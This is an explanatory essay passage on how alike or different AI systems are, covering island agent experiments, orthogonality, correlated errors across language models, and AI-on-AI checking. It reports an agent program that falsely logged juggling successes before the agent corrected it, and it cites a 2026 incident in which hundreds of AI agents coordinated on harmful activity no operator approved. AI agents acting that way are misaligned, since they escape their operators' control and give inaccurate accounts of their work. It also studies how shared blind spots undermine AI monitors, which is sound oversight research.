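The best candidate from the island is an episode in which an agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks, throwing and catching them in turn. The program reported 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a block takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The program had been grabbing each block again just after letting go of it. The agent withdrew its record, corrected the timing and managed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. The false record would have done just as well if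 the agent had wanted only a good story about juggling. But the template for its notes included an instruction to correct any belief that turned out to be wrong, and checking whether a program did what it reported is a large part of a coding assistant's work.

The drawings are weaker evidence. Much of the pleasure of drawing comes from looking at the result, and these agents could not see. After an agent laid out Cassiopeia, it got back a list of coordinates. It might have cared whether the coordinates were right, but the idea that a constellation is worth making almost certainly came from people who had looked at the sky.

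The agents' own accounts of their activities don't settle the matter, because a model that has learned what people do for fun has also learned what they say while doing it. Models' reports about inner states are also unreliable. When Szeider had each of the six models take over each agent's history and rate its own experience on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratings for the same history could be as far apart as 1 and 9. Some of the agents' behaviour also seems more human because of how it was described. An AI judge wrote the summaries in Cloos and colleagues' catalogue of 682 episodes of play, and the judge chose the word "rite" for the GPT agent's work on its markers.

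A better test would make a theme compete with something else. Researchers could make each drawing use up cubes the agent needed for climbing, or replace the cubes and the ring with objects that don't suggest any human game. An agent that was only reproducing common themes would probably move on to whatever the new objects brought to mind, while one that was interested in drawing would look for a way to keep drawing.

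## How much AI systems would differ from one another

The 13 Claude agents on the island ended up with different histories, although they ran on one model and began with the same instructions. Agents running on other companies' models differed from them more, but all the agents had learned from much the same human text. Some theorists expect AI systems to vary far more than these agents did, because there are so many ways to build a mind.

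### The space of possible minds

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) that no single line separates things with minds from things without them. He wanted researchers to explore the full range of possible designs, including people, other animals and machines. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a map of possible minds on which all of humanity fits into one tiny circle. People are alike partly because humans reproduce sexually. A complex organ needs many genes working together, so it can't evolve unless nearly everyone has most of them. Nothing similar limits how much one machine can differ from another. Bostrom compared the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains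 were nearly identical by the standard of what is possible.

*If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical AI that wants 200 different things, none of them human. It likes a kind of symmetry slightly different from the kind humans like. It also likes code that uses memory elegantly, because that instinct once helped with some other goal and training fixed it in the AI's weights. Such an AI might study memory layouts that would not interest any person.

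The size of the space of possible AI designs is weak evidence about which ones people will build. Nearly all the pages in a bookshop are readable, even though nearly all possible pages of letters are gibberish, because nobody writes books by choosing letters at random. AI developers also choose designs deliberately, usually by starting from something that works and changing it a little.

The size of the space of possible minds also depends on whether one counts sets of weights or the minds they produce. If a layer of a network has 1,000 units, a programmer can put them in any order and rearrange the weights to match without changing what the network does. There are more than 10^2,500 such orders, so a huge number of different sets of weights can produce the same mind.

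The argument gives a good reason not to assume that a machine will be like a person, but machines that are unlike people can still be like one another. If training gave one AI a useless preference for tidy memory, similar training might give its competitors the same preference.

### Whether knowledge would bring goals together

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary almost independently. He defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, which doesn't include wanting the right ends. If he is right, two equally intelligent systems could differ as the couriers did, with one eager to learn something that is worthless to the other.

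Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* connects this view with David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions. It contrasts him with Immanuel Kant, whose followers, it says, think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. It suggests that the search for knowledge might lead to this convergence, because every rational agent wants knowledge, whatever its goals. A superintelligence would not be content with the human understanding of the universe, and might discover a God or a reason why the universe exists. That discovery might change the desires of any rational agent that made it. People can't rule this out until they understand the universe themselves.

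The essay accepts that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants without being a rational agent in Kant's sense. Nothing would then make its goals converge with anyone else's. But the essay argues that a reliably friendly AI would have to be a rational agent, because it would need to understand first-hand what it is like to have goals that others can thwart. So the systems people most want to build might be the most likely to converge, and they might converge on a purpose in which humans don't matter.

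A reader commenting on the essay objects that Hume never denied that facts can change desires. Someone who wants a glass of gin and learns that it holds gasoline will stop wanting to drink it. This fits Hume's view, because the person still wants gin. For goals to converge, knowledge would have to change what an agent wants for its own sake, and an agent like the maker of titanium cubes would resist that change. The reader also points out that Kant's basic principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, two perfect Kantians could agree about how to treat people but study different things, such as beetles and tax law.

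Even if the essay is right, goals would converge only after a system had made the discovery. Until then, its original goals would determine what it tried to learn. The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. The way developers build AI systems makes some combinations much more likely than others.

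### What pushes AI systems towards sameness

Language models from competing companies learn from overlapping collections of text, and most are transformers. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass one model's tendencies to another. The companies compete on the same tests and for the same customers, so they reward their models for many of the same things.

Researchers have only partly worked out how much each of these matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. This agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture,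 so most of it would remain between models that shared neither.

Changing the architecture may not make AI systems differ much. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found signs that alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models with several different architectures come to rely on increasingly long sequences of words as they train. This similarity would make sense if the data and the task of predicting it largely determine what a model learns, but nobody has yet separated the causes cleanly.

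How much AI systems vary also depends on whether one compares copies of one model, models from different companies, or today's language models with whatever designs come later.

### Copies of one model

Copies with the same weights can differ only in their input, such as the notes the island agents kept, and in the random choice of words. In the alchemy game, where each run started afresh, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the same potion every time.

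In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single model repeats itself. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used another network to turn every answer into a list of numbers. They measured roughly how alike two answers were by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

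A company can also train a model again from scratch, with the same design and data but a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 such runs, ten at each of five model sizes. The runs generally developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the next token. They measured the difference between two models by

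KL = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. If one model gives two possible tokens 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 50% each, the difference is about 0.53 bits.

The models first grew more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps they grew apart, because each began to use context in its own way. After that the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Every model's predictions kept improving throughout, even while the models were growing apart. By the end they agreed well on frequent words but disagreed more about rare ones than they had before training. The largest of these models had only 410 million weights, and much larger models may agree more closely.

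Some abilities also depend on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add numbers fell into two groups, one that did well on longer numbers than it had trained on and one that did badly. The models differed only in their seeds. AlphaZero's choice between two chess replies also varied from one training run to the next.

If copies of a model behave alike, a developer can learn about all of them by studying one, but they can also fail together. Suppose a model accepts 10% of the false claims it sees. A copy that judged claims the same way would accept the same 10%, but if the second model were equally accurate and made its errors independently, both would accept only 1% of the false claims. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite the 2026 Hugging Face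 hack, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved and few agents refused.

### Models from different companies

Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models also resemble one another. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

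These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic, so they would score higher whoever wrote them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared topic explains only part of their similarity.

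Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models. The river appeared in about 80% of them. The next most common images were a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver, which appeared far less often. Asking the models to avoid clichés made the most common idea less dominant, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

People might be just as repetitive as language models, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared people and language models on creative tasks and found the models' answers much more alike. The models do seem less varied than people, though perhaps not by as much as talk of a hivemind suggests.

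Shared mistakes are better evidence that models are alike than shared metaphors or correct answers, because models that know a subject should agree on the correct answers. On a second set of 14,042 questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement occurs because certain wrong answers would tempt almost anyone. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

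Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They measured similarity by

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Without this correction, good models would look alike simply because they are usually right.

Mistakes in the answer key could also produce such a trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions. Two models that independently get 40% of questions wrong will both be wrong on about 157 of the questions with a correct key, and both will disagree with the key on about 7 of the other 20. If they get only 5% wrong, those numbers become about 2 and 18, and in most of the 18 cases both models will have given the same right answer. The tests that Goel and colleagues used were still hard for the models, so key mistakes probably explain little of their result,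 but they would matter more for today's much stronger models.

Comparisons with people suggest that the models share more of their errors than people do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that k correlated judges are worth is

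n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation. Nine judges were therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8.

Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. This favours the human panels, because an error that most people make counts as correct. It also makes every model error a disagreement with the human majority, and the nine models tended to disagree with that majority on the same questions. All nine did so on 51 of 1,000 questions, often by reporting a contradiction where most people saw none. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most alike.

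The gap is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among people. By Kohli's formula, the three models would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the human figures come from other research, and forecast errors can be correlated without any shared misunderstanding. For example, two forecasters who gave every event a probability of one half would have perfectly correlated errors.

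Most of this evidence concerns the answers models give. Models may differ more in what they choose to do, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did in the alchemy game. For example, two models with the same gaps in their knowledge of botany could still differ in whether they choose to look up a plant.

### When AI systems check one another

Developers increasingly use one model to check another, which works badly if both have the same blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will both accept a false claim:

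FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula to some pairs of equally accurate models.

| False claims each model accepts | Correlation between their errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
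| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Using checkers from different model families lowers the correlation, but not enough to help much. When Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that share rose slightly. The table suggests that a somewhat more accurate checker can be more useful than a somewhat more different one.

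An evaluator can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the evaluator can't detect the mistake this way.

AI judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

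Shared errors can affect people too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. The higher rate alone doesn't show that the models were unfair, since 20 perfect judges would all pick the same quarter and reject everyone else. Shared mistakes harm applicants because a person wrongly rejected by one firm is then wrongly rejected by the others as well.

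Some pairs of models are different enough to help each other. Tieman and Markou looked for such pairs among 38 models by compressing their answers to ordinary requests. If C(x) is the length of an answer after compression, and C(xy) the length of two answers compressed together, the distance between the answers is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Tieman and Markou measured the distance between two answers by how well they compress together, since answers that share many patterns compress better. If two answers take 500 bytes each alone and 600 together, the distance is 0.2, but if they take 950 together, it is 0.9. They then adjusted the distance to remove the effects of the answers' length and mix of characters. Models further apart on this adjusted measure gave the same wrong answers somewhat less often on all ten groups of tests. Groups of five models chosen to be far apart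 gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally able groups. Differences in the answers' meaning gave no further benefit once this measure was held constant.

On some tests, models rarely all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate science questions. The second result offers limited reassurance because the science questions are multiple choice with four options, so 52 independent guessers would almost never all be wrong. Even when at least one model is right, someone would still have to work out which model to believe.

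Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the weaker models. This is another reason to want variety, though competition and shared data seem to reduce it.

### Today's systems and later designs

Experiments can't yet compare current language models with future designs. Later systems may learn more from their own experience and less from human text, which would remove one of the strongest influences that current models share. Small early differences might then grow, as they did for the island agent that gave up on jumping and never climbed anything. A system's first discoveries would affect where it looked next, so two systems that began almost alike could become experts in different things.

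Other pressures would still push AI systems toward similarity. Companies would want systems that do profitable work, and instrumental convergence would lead systems with different goals to learn about some of the same subjects. Developers may also use today's models to write training material or design training tasks for their successors, which could pass on those models' habits, including mistakes, long after the original human text had lost most of its influence.

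If later designs turn out very different, much of what researchers know about current models may not apply to them. A method for finding the concept of a dog inside a transformer might fail on a system that learned about animals by sonar. Even a long safety record could mislead researchers. Suppose 50 language models in a row have asked for help when they were unsure of an instruction. If their behaviour is correlated at 0.4, they count as only about 2.4 independent cases under Kohli's formula, and all 50 are language models trained on human text.
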